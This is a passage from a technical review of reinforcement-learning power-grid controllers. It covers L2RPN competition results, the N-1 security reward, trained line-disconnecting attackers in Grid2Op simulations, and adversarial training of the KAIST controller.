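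The lujixiang controller came from the competition with attacks and still lost 28.73 points. Omnes and colleagues say they expected this because, even without attacks, it had failed one scenario and owed its high score to keeping energy losses low. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that having the opponent available was not enough to make a controller robust. They also do not report how much each team trained with the opponent switched on.

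Results on other weeks complicate the picture further. Chauhan and colleagues also compared controllers on a practice set of 24 attacked weeks that came with the competition's starting kit:

| Controller | Hidden weeks | Practice weeks |
|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | 61.05 | 61.06 |
| binbinchen | 52.42 | 3.96 |
| lujixiang | 45.00 | 53.96 |
| Expert rules | 22.53 | 51.44 |

On the practice weeks, binbinchen completed no scenarios, and a controller that followed expert rules beat it by 47 points. Chauhan and colleagues attribute binbinchen's poor results to overfitting, meaning it had learned the details of its training data rather than a general skill. However, binbinchen had kept its place when the organisers moved from one hidden set to another, and Marot reports that the whole ranking was stable between them. A fault in the rerun could also produce a collapse this large. Of the 2020 winners,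 only rl_agnet has similar scores on both sets, so only its robustness to these attacks looks well established.

Training the same controller once with the opponent and once without, then attacking both versions, would be a cleaner test, but Omnes and colleagues did not do this.

### Measuring security before an attack

A competition score shows whether a controller survived the attacks that happened to occur. Omnes and colleagues devised the N-1 reward to measure how well prepared the controller was for other attacks as well.

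At every step, they simulate the loss of each attackable line separately. A line's stability score S is 1 if its loss would cause no overload, and 0 otherwise. Over 24 full weeks and ten lines, that is nearly 484,000 simulated outages per controller. These simulations are only for evaluation, so the controller never has to run them. The opponent is switched off during these runs.

The ten scores then have to become one number. An average would treat all ten lines equally, so a grid with one fatal weakness would still get 0.9. A worst-case rule would take the lowest score, so a grid with one weakness would get the same 0 as a grid with ten. Omnes and colleagues wanted something in between. They sort the lines from worst to best at each step and give the line in position j the weight

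w(j) = exp(−λ × (j − 1) / (n − 1))

where n is the number of attackable lines. The N-1 reward is the sum of each line's weight times its score. With λ = 0 all the weights are equal, and as λ grows, the result approaches the worst-case rule.

They set λ so that the worst 20% of lines carry 95% of the total weight. For ten lines, that means the worst two, which requires a λ of about 13.5. Each weight is about 0.22 times the one before it, so the weights are 1, 0.22, 0.05, 0.01 and so on. They add up to about 1.29, of which the worst line has 78% and the second worst 17%.

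If one line is unsafe to lose, it takes the first position and contributes nothing. What remains is 0.29 out of 1.29, or about 0.22 of the maximum. The three rules compare as follows:

| Lines that are unsafe to lose | Equal weights | N-1 reward, as a share of its maximum | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0 |

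Most of the fall comes with the first unsafe line, which fits the N-1 standard. Averages over time are harder to interpret, because an average of 0.22 could come from a grid that always has exactly one unsafe line or from one that is fully secure 22% of the time and has many unsafe lines the rest of the time.

The N-1 reward also gives a 1% overload the same score of 0 as an 80% overload. It measures only preventive control, because the controller gets no chance to respond. In the earlier example with three parallel lines carrying 240 MW, losing any line overloads at least one other, so the N-1 reward would be 0 even for a controller that always removed the overload within the 15 minutes allowed.

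### Who was prepared

Omnes and colleagues averaged the N-1 reward over the 24 competition weeks. The reward fell for every controller when demand was high and recovered when demand was low. In the most heavily loaded weeks, no controller kept the grid secure for long.

rl_agnet had the highest average at all hours and in almost every week. For each of the ten attackable lines, a disconnection was also less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under reco_powerline.

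The other high scorers did much worse. Omnes and colleagues call the results of binbinchen and lujixiang disappointing. They found no substantial gain for binbinchen over reco_powerline, except sometimes at night, although binbinchen's competition score was almost five times as high. In almost every week, zenghsh3, the controller from the competition without attacks, did slightly worse than all the others, including the one that only reconnected lines.

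Omnes and colleagues' explanation is that binbinchen and lujixiang relied on corrective control, leaving the grid about as exposed as it would have been without them and dealing with the overload after a line was lost. This fits Marot and colleagues' observation that binbinchen made 173 substation changes in the whole competition test, or about one per attack, and usually did nothing after a single change. A grid that spends most of the week in its original layout will have nearly the same N-1 reward as one that nobody rearranges. The explanation is still a guess, because Omnes and colleagues left measuring how well any controller corrected overloads for future work.

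It also cannot explain rl_agnet's lead, since rl_agnet follows similar rules in quiet periods. Omnes and colleagues believe the opponent helped make rl_agnet secure. But binbinchen and lujixiang came from the same competition, with the same opponent available, and did not become noticeably more secure than the baseline. Another possible explanation is that rl_agnet always chooses, from its 100 candidates, the action that leaves the lowest maximum loading, which may create spare capacity that happens to be useful when a line is lost.

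Another weakness of the comparison with reco_powerline is that Omnes and colleagues do not explain how their averages treat the steps after a blackout. That controller scored only 25.75 without attacks, so the grid probably blacked out partway through many of its weeks. If the averages leave out the steps after a blackout, reco_powerline's would cover mainly the easier hours before it failed, and binbinchen, which lasted longer, would look worse by comparison than it was.

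## A trained attacker against competition winners

The opponent in the 2020 robustness competition used a fixed formula to choose which lines to disconnect. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the formula with a neural network trained to make particular controllers fail.

They used four controllers, named after the teams or methods behind them. KAIST won the 2020 WCCI competition, which had no attacker. Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Winning the L2RPN Challenge*, report that it avoided disaster in every test scenario. NANYANG came third in the same competition. PARL, the Baidu controller that appeared earlier as rl_agnet, won the robustness track. The fourth, D3QN, is a much weaker baseline from RTE's collection of example controllers.

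### The controller as part of the attacker's environment

Pan and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning, just as others train controllers. A controller trains on the simulated grid alone, while the attacker's environment also includes the controller, whose policy they keep fixed. The attacker observes the grid and disconnects a line, the controller responds, and the attacker then observes the combined effect. It can learn which outages work without knowing why the controller responds as it does.

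Freezing the controller makes training the attacker an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the controller were learning too, an attack that worked on one version might fail on the next.

The attacker's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed:

controller's reward per step = C − operating cost while the grid is running, and 0 after a blackout

attacker's reward per step = −(controller's reward)

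The operating cost is the energy lost in the lines plus the cost of redispatch. C is the much larger cost charged for a blackout, so the controller earns a positive reward at every step the grid survives. The attacker loses the same amount. It can reduce its losses a little by making the grid more expensive to run, or stop them by causing a blackout.

PARL earned about 895 units of reward per step without attacks and between about 860 and 910 under the different attackers. Nearly all of the fall in its total reward therefore came from shorter runs rather than higher operating costs.

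Training also favored quick attacks. It discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward one day ahead counted only about 6% as much as an immediate one. The attacker therefore had little to gain from weakening the grid on the first day to cause a blackout on the third.

Pan and colleagues trained the attacker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that shifts a policy towards actions that did better than expected while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. The attacker's network was small, with three layers of 128 units.

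### What the attacker could do

The attacker could disconnect about a sixth of the lines. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) lists 20 lines for the 14-substation grid in L2RPN and 59 for the 36-substation grid, so the attacker had about three lines to choose from on the first and ten on the second. Learning to attack was a much smaller problem than learning to defend, since PARL faced a grid with nearly 67,000 topology actions.

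Pan and colleagues did not let the attacker disconnect lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This deals with the unfairness that Grid2Op's developers warn about and gave the controller at least some time to respond to each remaining outage. The paper does not list the lines, so it is unclear whether the ten on the larger grid were the same ten as in the competition.

The attacker could strike once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours. Pan and colleagues chose this interval to avoid constant blackouts during training and to reflect the practical limits on a real attacker. They do not state how long each attack lasted.

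### White-box and transfer attacks

Pan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target controller's parameters. In a black-box transfer attack, it does not, so its designers train their own controller, train the attacker against that, and then use the attacker on the target. In both cases, the attacker can train on a simulation of the grid.

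The paper presents the white-box attack as unrealistic but useful as an upper bound on how strong a learned attacker can be. PPO learns by trial and error, so the attacker only needs to run the controller many times and observe the results, and its training never uses the controller's parameters. An attack that did use them, or the same attack with more training, could be stronger. The white-box results are therefore better understood as examples of what an attacker can do with unlimited practice than as an upper bound.

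### Results against KAIST and PARL

Pan and colleagues tested each combination on ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days) and ran three trials. They compared the learned attacker with no attacks and with two simpler attackers, one purely random and the other using the weighted random rule from Omnes and colleagues. Every attacker had a 50-step interval.

Each cell gives the mean number of steps survived, followed by the mean reward:

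| Controller and grid | No attacks | Random | Weighted random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 substations | 813 / 73.8 | 343 / 19.0 | 322 / 18.9 | 160 / −15.4 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 / 41.2 | 55 / −67.6 | 44 / −69.7 | 35 / −80.8 |
| PARL, 36 substations | 864 / 772,900 | 104 / 94,700 | 155 / 139,900 | 7 / 6,000 |

KAIST's rewards are on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is the score for doing nothing on a grid without attacks. PARL's are raw totals, because Pan and colleagues did not have the data to convert them. They also warn against comparing the rows, since each comes from a different competition environment.

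The results are clearest for PARL, which completed all ten scenarios without attacks, survived 104 steps on average under random attacks, and survived 7 under the learned attacker. The random and learned attackers attacked at the same interval, so the difference between 104 and 7 steps comes from how they chose their attacks.

Weighted random attacks did less damage to PARL than purely random ones. Loading may have been a poor guide to which outages were dangerous. PARL came from the competition that used the weighted random opponent, so its developers may also have prepared it for the lines that this opponent tends to choose.

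On the small grid, the learned attacker roughly halved KAIST's survival compared with the other two attackers. It made much less difference on the larger grid, where random attacks already cut KAIST's survival from 738 steps to 55 and the learned attacker cut it to 35. In the paper's defence experiment, the KAIST controller without adversarial training survived 46 steps under the learned attacker and 44 under weighted random attacks. Survival times alone provide little evidence that training made the attacker more dangerous to KAIST on that grid.

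### How often the attacks came

Pan and colleagues note that even random attacks can reduce performance by more than 70%, which they take as a sign that the controllers are fragile. Part of the drop comes from the test conditions, which allow about 17 attacks in three days (one every 50 steps), compared with three at the competition's rate of one a day.

Attack frequency affects how long a controller survives, even if it handles each attack equally well. Suppose a controller always survives its first attack and fails as soon as the second begins. With attacks every 50 steps, it would last between 50 and 100 steps, depending on when the first one came, or up to around a tenth of the scenario. At the competition's rate, the second attack would come on the second day, so it would last between 288 and 575 steps, or up to two-thirds of the scenario.

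Frequent attacks also leave less time to recover. The paper does not give the duration of each attack. If it was 48 steps, as in the competition, the controller would have had two steps between attacks, and a line would have been under attack 96% of the time, compared with 17% in the competition. If the attacks were shorter, the difference would be smaller.

PARL did better at the slower attack rate. It lost only about a seventh of its competition score when Omnes and colleagues added attacks, while random attacks in Pan and colleagues' test cut its survival by 88%. The measures differ, and the competition score probably understates the damage, but the contrast is still large.

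Frequency may not explain all of it. Under random attacks, PARL failed after 104 steps on average, having faced two or three attacks. In the competition, it faced seven attacks a week and kept six-sevenths of its score, which would be very unlikely if two or three attacks were usually enough to make it fail. The lines that Pan and colleagues chose may have been more dangerous, or the lack of recovery time may have made each attack harder to handle. Running the random attacker again at one attack a day would help separate these explanations.

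### What "over 90%" refers to

In their list of contributions, Pan and colleagues write that white-box and transfer attacks caused performance drops of over 90% in the winning controllers. This is right for survival in white-box attacks on the larger grid, which fell by 99% for PARL's controller and 95% for KAIST's. On the 14-substation grid, survival fell by 80% for KAIST's controller.

Percentage changes in reward have little meaning because the scale goes below zero and its zero point is a convention. KAIST's fall from 41.2 to −80.8 is a drop of 296%, but it would be 86% if measured from the bottom of the scale at −100. Survival does not have this problem because it has a natural zero.

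The scale does have one advantage over the competition's, which is that its zero stays fixed when the attacks begin, because it is the do-nothing controller's score on a grid without attacks. A reward of −80.8 means that KAIST under attack did far worse than the do-nothing controller did without attacks.

### A blackout after seven steps

PARL's survival of 7 steps is hard to reconcile with the test rules in the paper, which allow an attack every 50 steps and say that attackers "cannot immediately attack". If this means that the first attack comes at step 50, PARL should have lasted at least that long, because it never failed without attacks. KAIST's averages of 35 and 44 steps are also hard to explain, since they too are below 50.

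One possible explanation is that the paper counts steps from the first attack, but PARL's reward makes this less likely. At about 900 units per step, seven steps would give roughly the 6,000 that the paper reports, while 57 steps would give about 51,000. Unless the paper also counts reward from the first attack, the scenarios did end after about seven steps, and the first attack must have come almost at the beginning.

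That would be physically plausible, because with Grid2Op's default overload allowance, an outage that overloads several lines can start a cascade within 15 minutes. It would also fit Pan and colleagues' statement that the learned attacker needed only one attack to cause a blackout in most runs. (On the 14-substation grid, KAIST's average of 160 steps leaves time for three or four attacks.) But an attack in the first few steps is hard to reconcile with "cannot immediately attack", and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

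The main finding does not depend on the answer. If both controllers' totals were missing 50 steps, PARL would have survived 57 steps out of 864 and KAIST 85 on the larger grid, which would still be falls of 93% and 88%. The answer matters more for repeating the experiment, because an attack at the start of a scenario also gives the controller no time to prepare the grid.

### Attacking a controller that the attacker has never met

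For the transfer test, Pan and colleagues trained attackers against KAIST, NANYANG and D3QN, and used each of them on all three controllers. For every trained attacker, they ran three attacks on each controller and kept the lowest score, so the figures lean towards the worst case. Each cell again gives steps survived and reward:

| Attacker | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 / 47.9 | 451 / 2.7 | 128 / −80.5 |
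| Trained on KAIST | 18 / −81.7 | 98 / −64.9 | 27 / −91.2 |
| Trained on NANYANG | 118 / −49.2 | 186 / −50.6 | 27 / −92.2 |
| Trained on D3QN | 444 / −23.1 | 409 / −6.8 | 25 / −94.1 |

The attacker trained on KAIST cut NANYANG's survival from 451 steps to 98, while the attacker trained on NANYANG itself cut it to 186. The transfer attack was therefore stronger than the white-box attack on the same controller, which is further evidence that the white-box attacks were not an upper bound on the damage.

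Pan and colleagues conclude that training against a stronger controller produces a stronger attacker. The table fits this, although with only three controllers it could be a coincidence. A plausible explanation is that D3QN fails after 128 steps even without an attack, so an attacker that trains on it sees little of the later hours and gains only a little more reward by choosing well. KAIST usually keeps the grid running, so an attacker that trains on it loses a lot of reward when it chooses a bad line.

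None of the attacks on a different controller reached the 90% mark. The largest drops in survival were 85% for KAIST, 79% for D3QN and 78% for NANYANG. These are still severe, and Pan and colleagues reasonably conclude that keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence. However, all of their attackers trained on the grid they later attacked, so the experiment does not test an attacker working from an inaccurate model of the grid.

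KAIST lasts much longer than NANYANG when there are no attacks, but Pan and colleagues argue that it is probably more brittle. They cite the results for the attackers trained on KAIST and on D3QN. The first comparison is unfair to KAIST, because that attacker was trained on it. In the second, KAIST has the lower reward but survives slightly longer, 444 steps to NANYANG's 409. The attacker trained on NANYANG provides better evidence of KAIST's brittleness, since it still brought KAIST down sooner, after 118 steps compared with 186 for NANYANG.

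Pan and colleagues suggest that NANYANG may be more robust because it combines two controllers and uses the one with the better expected result in the current state. They did not run either controller alone to test this.

### Did the attacker find critical lines?

An attack could transfer between controllers for two reasons. The controllers might share a weakness, such as responding wrongly to a certain outage, or the attacker might have found critical lines, whose loss endangers the grid under almost any controller. Pan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that an attacker that only exploited weaknesses specific to KAIST would not have worked so well against NANYANG and D3QN.

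In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2020) had already used reinforcement learning to train attackers to find damaging sequences of line outages. They used the results to decide which lines to protect with limited resources, whereas Pan and colleagues were testing controllers.

The paper gives one example of a critical line. When the learned attacker disconnects the line between substations 2 and 3 on the 14-substation grid, three other lines exceed their thermal limits. A random attack typically overloads none. This supports the explanation, since the overloads result from power rerouting through the network. But this is a single outage, and the paper does not report how often the attacker chose each line, so we can't tell what it usually does.

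By contrast, the attacker trained on D3QN left KAIST running for 444 steps, whereas random attacks in the earlier test brought KAIST down after 55. The two tests may not be fully comparable, but the gap is so large that this attacker was probably choosing lines that were fairly harmless to KAIST. Training on D3QN had not taught it which lines are critical in general.

The random results allow a rough estimate of how many lines were dangerous. Suppose m of the ten attackable lines bring down a given controller when lost, and the others do no harm. A random attacker would then need 10/m attacks on average to hit a dangerous line. PARL faced two or three random attacks before it failed, so m is about three to five. KAIST faced one or two, so at least half of the lines were dangerous for it. The real number could be lower if the effects of successive outages build up.

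This would explain why training the attacker made a large difference against PARL but little against KAIST. If most lines are dangerous, a random choice is nearly as good as a trained one. Finding "critical lines" for KAIST is then also less striking, because an attacker could hardly avoid them.

The transfer table has no row for random attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the damage to NANYANG came from the attacker's training. Random attacks might also have cut its survival from 451 steps to around 100. It would also be useful to compare the trained network with an attacker that always disconnects the same line. If that attacker did as well, the network would have learned which line to attack but nothing about when to attack it.

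Pan and colleagues could have tried every line for the first attack in each scenario. With ten scenarios and about ten lines, this would have taken around 100 runs per controller. They would have found the worst possible single attack at that moment and could have judged the trained attacker against it. The runs would also have shown directly whether the same lines were dangerous to every controller.

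### How much ten scenarios can show

The paper's standard errors come from only three trials, so the results are less certain than they look. Under the learned attacker, KAIST survives an average of 35 steps on the larger grid, with a standard error of 6. A 95% confidence interval from three trials extends about 4.3 standard errors in each direction, so KAIST's runs from 9 to 61 steps and includes the averages for both simpler attackers. PARL's figures are 7 with a standard error of 1 and 104 with a standard error of 4, and their intervals are far apart.

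The paper gives three results for KAIST against an attacker trained on it, with survival of 35, 18 and 46 steps. Slight differences in procedure may account for some of the spread, but a gap of ten or twenty steps between two attackers is still not a safe basis for ranking them.

Repeating the trials does not add new scenarios. The ten three-day periods cover only 30 days, and the risk of an outage depends heavily on demand, which changes with the season. The paper does not report when its scenarios took place. If the first attack always came near the start, the results also depend on the grid's state in the opening hour of just ten scenarios.

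Pan and colleagues expect their results to hold for real grids because their test grids are approaching realistic size. This is optimistic for a network of 36 substations. The experiment does establish the narrower but still important point that a controller can win a competition in which attacks are random and fail almost at once against an attacker trained against it.

### What later work has repeated

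No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with a trained attacker that disconnects lines. *Automating Power Networks*, by Pan, Lee and Zhang, describes a workshop version of the same project, so it is not an independent replication. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, summarises the findings without retesting them.

Most later experiments returned to attackers with fixed rules. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) used the 2020 competition's opponent, and *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) used a rule that disconnects highly loaded lines. The 2026 competition also had a rule-based opponent, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe.

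*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes the closest successor, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed controller. The attacker falsifies the controller's measurements and does not disconnect lines, so the work supports the general method but cannot confirm which outages are dangerous.

Repeating the experiment exactly would require knowing which lines can be attacked, how long each attack lasts and when the first one starts. Pan and colleagues wrote that they would publish their code, which should contain all three details.

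## Training a controller against the trained attacker

Pan and colleagues also trained KAIST, one of the controllers their attacker had beaten, while the attacker disconnected power lines. After this training, KAIST survived about seven times as long against the same attacker. They did not train a new attacker against the improved controller, so its worst-case performance is still unknown.

### The max-min problem

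Write θ for the controller's parameters, θ′ for the attacker's, and J(θ, θ′) for the total reward that the controller can expect when it faces that attacker. The aim of robust training is

max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

The inner part finds the attacker that does the most harm to a given controller, and the outer part picks the controller whose worst case is best. This is the game that Omnes and colleagues described, written in terms of the parameters of two neural networks.

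Robust adversarial reinforcement learning alternates between training the attacker against a frozen controller and training the controller against the frozen attacker. Pan and colleagues decided against this method, citing earlier evidence that it converges slowly and does not make the controller more robust.

Training the controller and attacker in turns can fail to improve the controller's worst case. In a simplified example, a controller can prepare the grid for the loss of line A or line B, but not both. The controller lasts 800 steps if the attacker hits the line it prepared for, and 100 steps otherwise. If the controller prepares for A, the attacker learns to hit B. The controller then learns to prepare for B, and the attacker goes back to A. Every round of training succeeds, but the worst case is always 100 steps. A controller that chose between the two preparations at random, with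 equal probability, would average 450 steps against either attack, but training against only the latest attacker may never find that solution.

Pan and colleagues instead kept one trained attacker, θ′₀, and solved

max over θ of J(θ, θ′₀)

Freezing the attacker makes training the controller an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, just as freezing the controller did for training the attacker. But a controller's expected reward against one attacker is never lower than against the worst attacker, so a test against θ′₀ may overstate the controller's robustness. In the example, a controller that has learned to prepare for B lasts 800 steps against the attacker it trained with and 100 against a new one. Pan and colleagues left the full max-min problem for future work.

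### The training procedure

They first trained KAIST for 100 epochs, or rounds of training, without attacks, and then for another 100 with the frozen attacker. Training under attack from random parameters had been difficult, perhaps because an untrained controller fails so soon under attack that it has little to learn from.

During the second 100 epochs, training worked as follows:

1. The attacker observes the grid and disconnects a line, if the 50-step interval between attacks allows it.
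2. The simulator calculates the new power flows.
3. The controller observes the result and acts.
4. The simulator moves to the next state and records the controller's observation, action and reward.
5. After collecting a batch of these records, the training program adjusts the controller's parameters to raise its expected reward. The attacker's parameters stay the same.

Pan and colleagues repeated the procedure with the random and weighted random attackers. They used only the KAIST controller, because the others either had no public training code or did not perform as well.

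### Four kinds of training, four kinds of test

The tests again used ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, on the 36-substation grid. Pan and colleagues ran each trained model three times and kept the lowest score. Each cell below gives the mean number of steps survived, followed by the mean reward, with standard errors across three trained models:

| Attacks in training | No attacks in test | Random | Weighted random | Learned |
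|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 ± 26 / 41.2 ± 3.4 | 65 ± 13 / −72.1 ± 1.2 | 44 ± 4 / −72.9 ± 5.1 | 46 ± 10 / −76.5 ± 2.6 |
| Random | 746 ± 59 / 42.2 ± 6.9 | 102 ± 32 / −60.2 ± 7.8 | 141 ± 7 / −51.4 ± 0.3 | 24 ± 8 / −85.7 ± 0.8 |
| Weighted random | 776 ± 9 / 44.9 ± 1.1 | 91 ± 40 / −69.3 ± 7.6 | 108 ± 22 / −54.9 ± 5.3 | 39 ± 16 / −82.8 ± 4.5 |
| Learned | 864 ± 0 / 56.3 ± 0.1 | 308 ± 32 / −24.1 ± 3.6 | 419 ± 6.7 / −16.3 ± 1.7 | 333 ± 16 / −39.0 ± 4.9 |

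Training against the learned attacker gave the best result in every column. It raised survival from 46 to 333 steps under the learned attacker, from 44 to 419 under weighted random attacks, and from 738 to the full 864 without attacks.

The hardened controller is still far from secure. It lasts about 28 hours under the learned attacker, and its reward of −39.0 is worse than that of doing nothing on a grid without attacks.

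With only three models per row, the 95% confidence intervals are again wide. Adversarial training still clearly improves survival under the learned attacker, raising the interval from 3 to 89 steps to 264 to 402. The gains under random and weighted random attacks are also clear. The improvement without attacks is less certain, since the original controller's interval extends to 850 steps, just short of 864.

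The benefit of training against random attacks is much harder to establish. Survival under random attacks rose from 65 to 102 steps, but the intervals overlap widely. Survival clearly improved only under weighted random attacks, from 44 to 141 steps.

Random training may also have made KAIST weaker against the learned attacker. Its reward was −85.7 with random training and −76.5 without adversarial training. However, the interval around −76.5 runs from about −88 to −65, which includes −85.7, so the results do not show that random training did harm, though they give no sign that it helped.

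### What the controller may have learned

The controller trained against the learned attacker also did better under random attacks than the one trained against random attacks, with 308 steps to 102. Training against a demanding attacker apparently helped KAIST handle other outages too.

By the same rough estimate as in the previous section, only one or two of the ten lines are still dangerous after the training, compared with at least half before it. The estimate assumes that each attack is equally likely to hit any of the ten lines and that attacks come every 50 steps, so surviving 308 steps means facing about six of them. Pan and colleagues do not report which lines the attacker chose during training, so it is unclear whether KAIST was trained against attacks on many lines or learned a general skill from attacks on a few.

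The paper compares the two versions of KAIST after the line between substations 9 and 10 is lost. One step later, the original controller has an overloaded line between substations 4 and 5, while the hardened one has spread the power better. After six steps, the original controller's grid becomes unstable, and a blackout soon follows.

Pan and colleagues credit the hardened controller with a quick response, but a large difference after one step could also mean that the controller had arranged the grid more safely before the attack. They did not use the N-1 reward from the 2020 competition study, which could help distinguish these explanations.

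Training against the trained attacker also improved KAIST's performance without attacks. Extra practice may be part of the reason. KAIST acts only when a line nears its limit, which attacks make more frequent, and van der Sar and colleagues note that controllers of this type can train slowly because they act so rarely. However, random attacks also give KAIST more practice, and training with them barely changed its performance on the undisturbed grid. More practice, or simply 100 extra epochs of training, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

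### An attacker that adapts

The attacker had learned to exploit the old controller, and it lost most of its advantage over random attacks after the controller was trained against it. The hardened KAIST controller survived 333 steps against the learned attacker and 308 against random attacks, a difference well within the margin of error.

An adaptive attacker would retrain against the hardened KAIST controller to find the outages that still bring it down. If survival fell back to around 46 steps, most of the apparent robustness would be specific to the old attacker. If it stayed near 300, the case for adversarial training would be much stronger. The good results under random attacks make a complete collapse less likely, but random attacks are a poor substitute for this test because they rarely concentrate on the one or two lines that may still be dangerous.

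Pan and colleagues could have run an easier check by reusing the transfer-test attackers trained on NANYANG and D3QN, but their comparison of defences includes neither attacker.

Testing a controller against even one new attacker might not be enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in general, tests each controller against 2,328 trained attackers from three families, because training settings that produce a strong attacker against one defence often produce a weak one against another. The study also warns against judging a controller by its average result. In one comparison, a controller that fails catastrophically against some attackers has a better mean and median than one that never does. The study prefers conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst results, such as the worst 5%.

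Training thousands of attackers on Grid2Op would take a lot of computation, because each training run needs many power-flow calculations. Testing the hardened KAIST controller against a handful of attackers, trained with different settings and random seeds, would still be more informative than testing it only against the attacker used in its training.

It is also unknown whether the method would work for other controllers, such as PARL, whose performance had fallen the most. The defence results come from one grid, and KAIST has not been tested on the loss of lines that the attacker could not disconnect.

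### Later experiments with Grid2Op's opponents

Van der Sar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 14-substation grid in 2025. They trained one set of controllers with random line attacks and another without, using five random seeds for each, and tested both sets with and without attacks. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes what appears to be the same opponent, which disconnects a random line for four hours, twice a day.

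| Training | Steps survived without attacks | Steps survived with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 87.31% | 4.69% |
| With attacks | 57.89% | 5.74% |

Training with attacks reduced the share of steps the controllers survived by almost 30 percentage points on the undisturbed grid and raised it by about one point under attack. The scenarios last about 8,000 steps, so the gain is roughly 80 steps, or seven hours. No controller completed a scenario with attacks.

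This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training with attacks, which the 2020 competition did not do, but the two sets of controllers were also trained with different settings. Those trained with attacks had an added incentive to try varied actions, and their training made three times as many passes over each batch of data. Van der Sar and colleagues found that such settings can change the results substantially, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference.

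Their result may be so much worse than that of Pan and colleagues because the controllers appear to have faced attacks from the beginning, without first training on an undisturbed grid. The training curve suggests that the controllers never learned effectively, and extending training from 100,000 to 500,000 interactions did not help. Pan and colleagues had the same kind of difficulty when they started from random parameters.

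Restricting the controllers to nine robust substation arrangements helped about as much as training with attacks. It raised survival under attack from 4.69% to 5.38% for controllers trained without attacks, and from 5.74% to 6.90% for those trained with them. But on the undisturbed grid, it cut survival from 87.31% to 56.23% for the first group and from 57.89% to 41.94% for the second.

A more favourable result comes from a grid with only five substations. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano Batanero, Fernández Pascual and Barbero Jiménez, 2025) measured how much training a controller needed before it could complete a given week and never fail it in later checks. For one week not used in training, the paper's main design needed an average of 1.6 million training steps without an opponent and 0.12 million with one.

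The first average has a standard deviation of 2.47 million steps across five runs. Figures like these would result if four runs became stable after about half a million steps and the fifth never did, since the paper records a run that never becomes stable as 6 million steps. In that case, the opponent would have made typical training about four times as fast and prevented one failure. But the measure uses weeks without attacks, so it is evidence of faster and steadier learning and doesn't test whether the controller survives attacks better.

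### Training in stages, and training both sides

No Grid2Op study from 2022 to 2026 appears to have trained a controller and a line-disconnecting attacker in turn, or to have used a curriculum that moves from easy line outages to harder ones.

*Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known curriculum for this task, which gradually tightens the rules for overloaded lines. It uses pypownet, Grid2Op's predecessor. In the first stage, overloaded lines never trip, but the controller still loses reward for overloading them. In the second, a line trips only after a long and severe overload. The third restores the normal rules. The resulting controller completed 120 of 150 test weeks on the 14-substation grid, while one trained under the normal rules from the start completed only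 a few. A curriculum of outages could follow the same pattern, starting with short attacks on lightly loaded lines.

Some experiments on other energy systems train both the attacker and the defender, but their attackers tamper with measurements instead of disconnecting lines. In *ROAM* (2026), a study of smart-grid security, the attacker first trains for 10,000 steps against a frozen defender, and then the two train in alternation. The final test uses the same fully trained attacker against two defenders instead of training a separate attacker to beat each one.

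*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) gives some support to Pan and colleagues' doubts about training both sides. The attacker came to dominate the controller in self-play, one of the paper's training methods. Self-play also produced the strongest attacker against a separate expert controller. If a method had the same outcome on Grid2Op, it might be more useful for testing a hardened controller than for producing one.

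## Rule-based and learned controllers under the same attacks

Developers can prepare a controller for line losses by training it against an attacker or by giving it better rules. *Managing power grids through topology actions*, a 2023 study led by Malte Lehna of the German research institute Fraunhofer IEE, compared rule-based and learned controllers on the 2020 robustness competition's grid, with the competition's opponent active. The best rule-based controller scored 48.90 and the learned one 49.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

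### Building a short list of actions

Lehna and colleagues started from binbinchen, Huawei's second-placed entry. In that entry, the Teacher searches greedily for useful actions, and the Tutor is a rule-based controller that uses them. The Junior is a network that imitates the Tutor, and the Senior is the same network after reinforcement learning.

The Teacher searches for an action whenever a line's loading passes 0.925, and the developers keep the actions it chooses most often. Of Huawei's 208 actions, 62 came from a Teacher that ran while the developers disconnected important lines, so even the rule-based Tutor was partly prepared for attacks.

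Lehna and colleagues added 300 actions from a second Teacher, which ranks candidates by an N-1 check. It simulates each candidate action a together with the loss of each line l on a chosen list, and records the worst result:

worst(a) = max over l of [ highest loading on any line after action a and the loss of l ]

It then picks the action with the lowest worst(a). Suppose one action leaves the highest loading at 0.85, but the worst further line loss would raise it to 1.20. Another leaves it at 0.89, and the worst further loss would raise it to 0.97. An ordinary search picks the first action, and the N-1 search picks the second.

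Testing all of this grid's 66,918 topology actions against ten possible line disconnections would take almost 670,000 simulations for one decision. The Teacher can run these simulations in advance, but a controller can't run them all during operation.

### How the two controllers decide

The improved Tutor and the Senior share most of their rules. Both reconnect lines as soon as the simulator allows, and neither looks for a new topology action until a line's loading passes 0.9.

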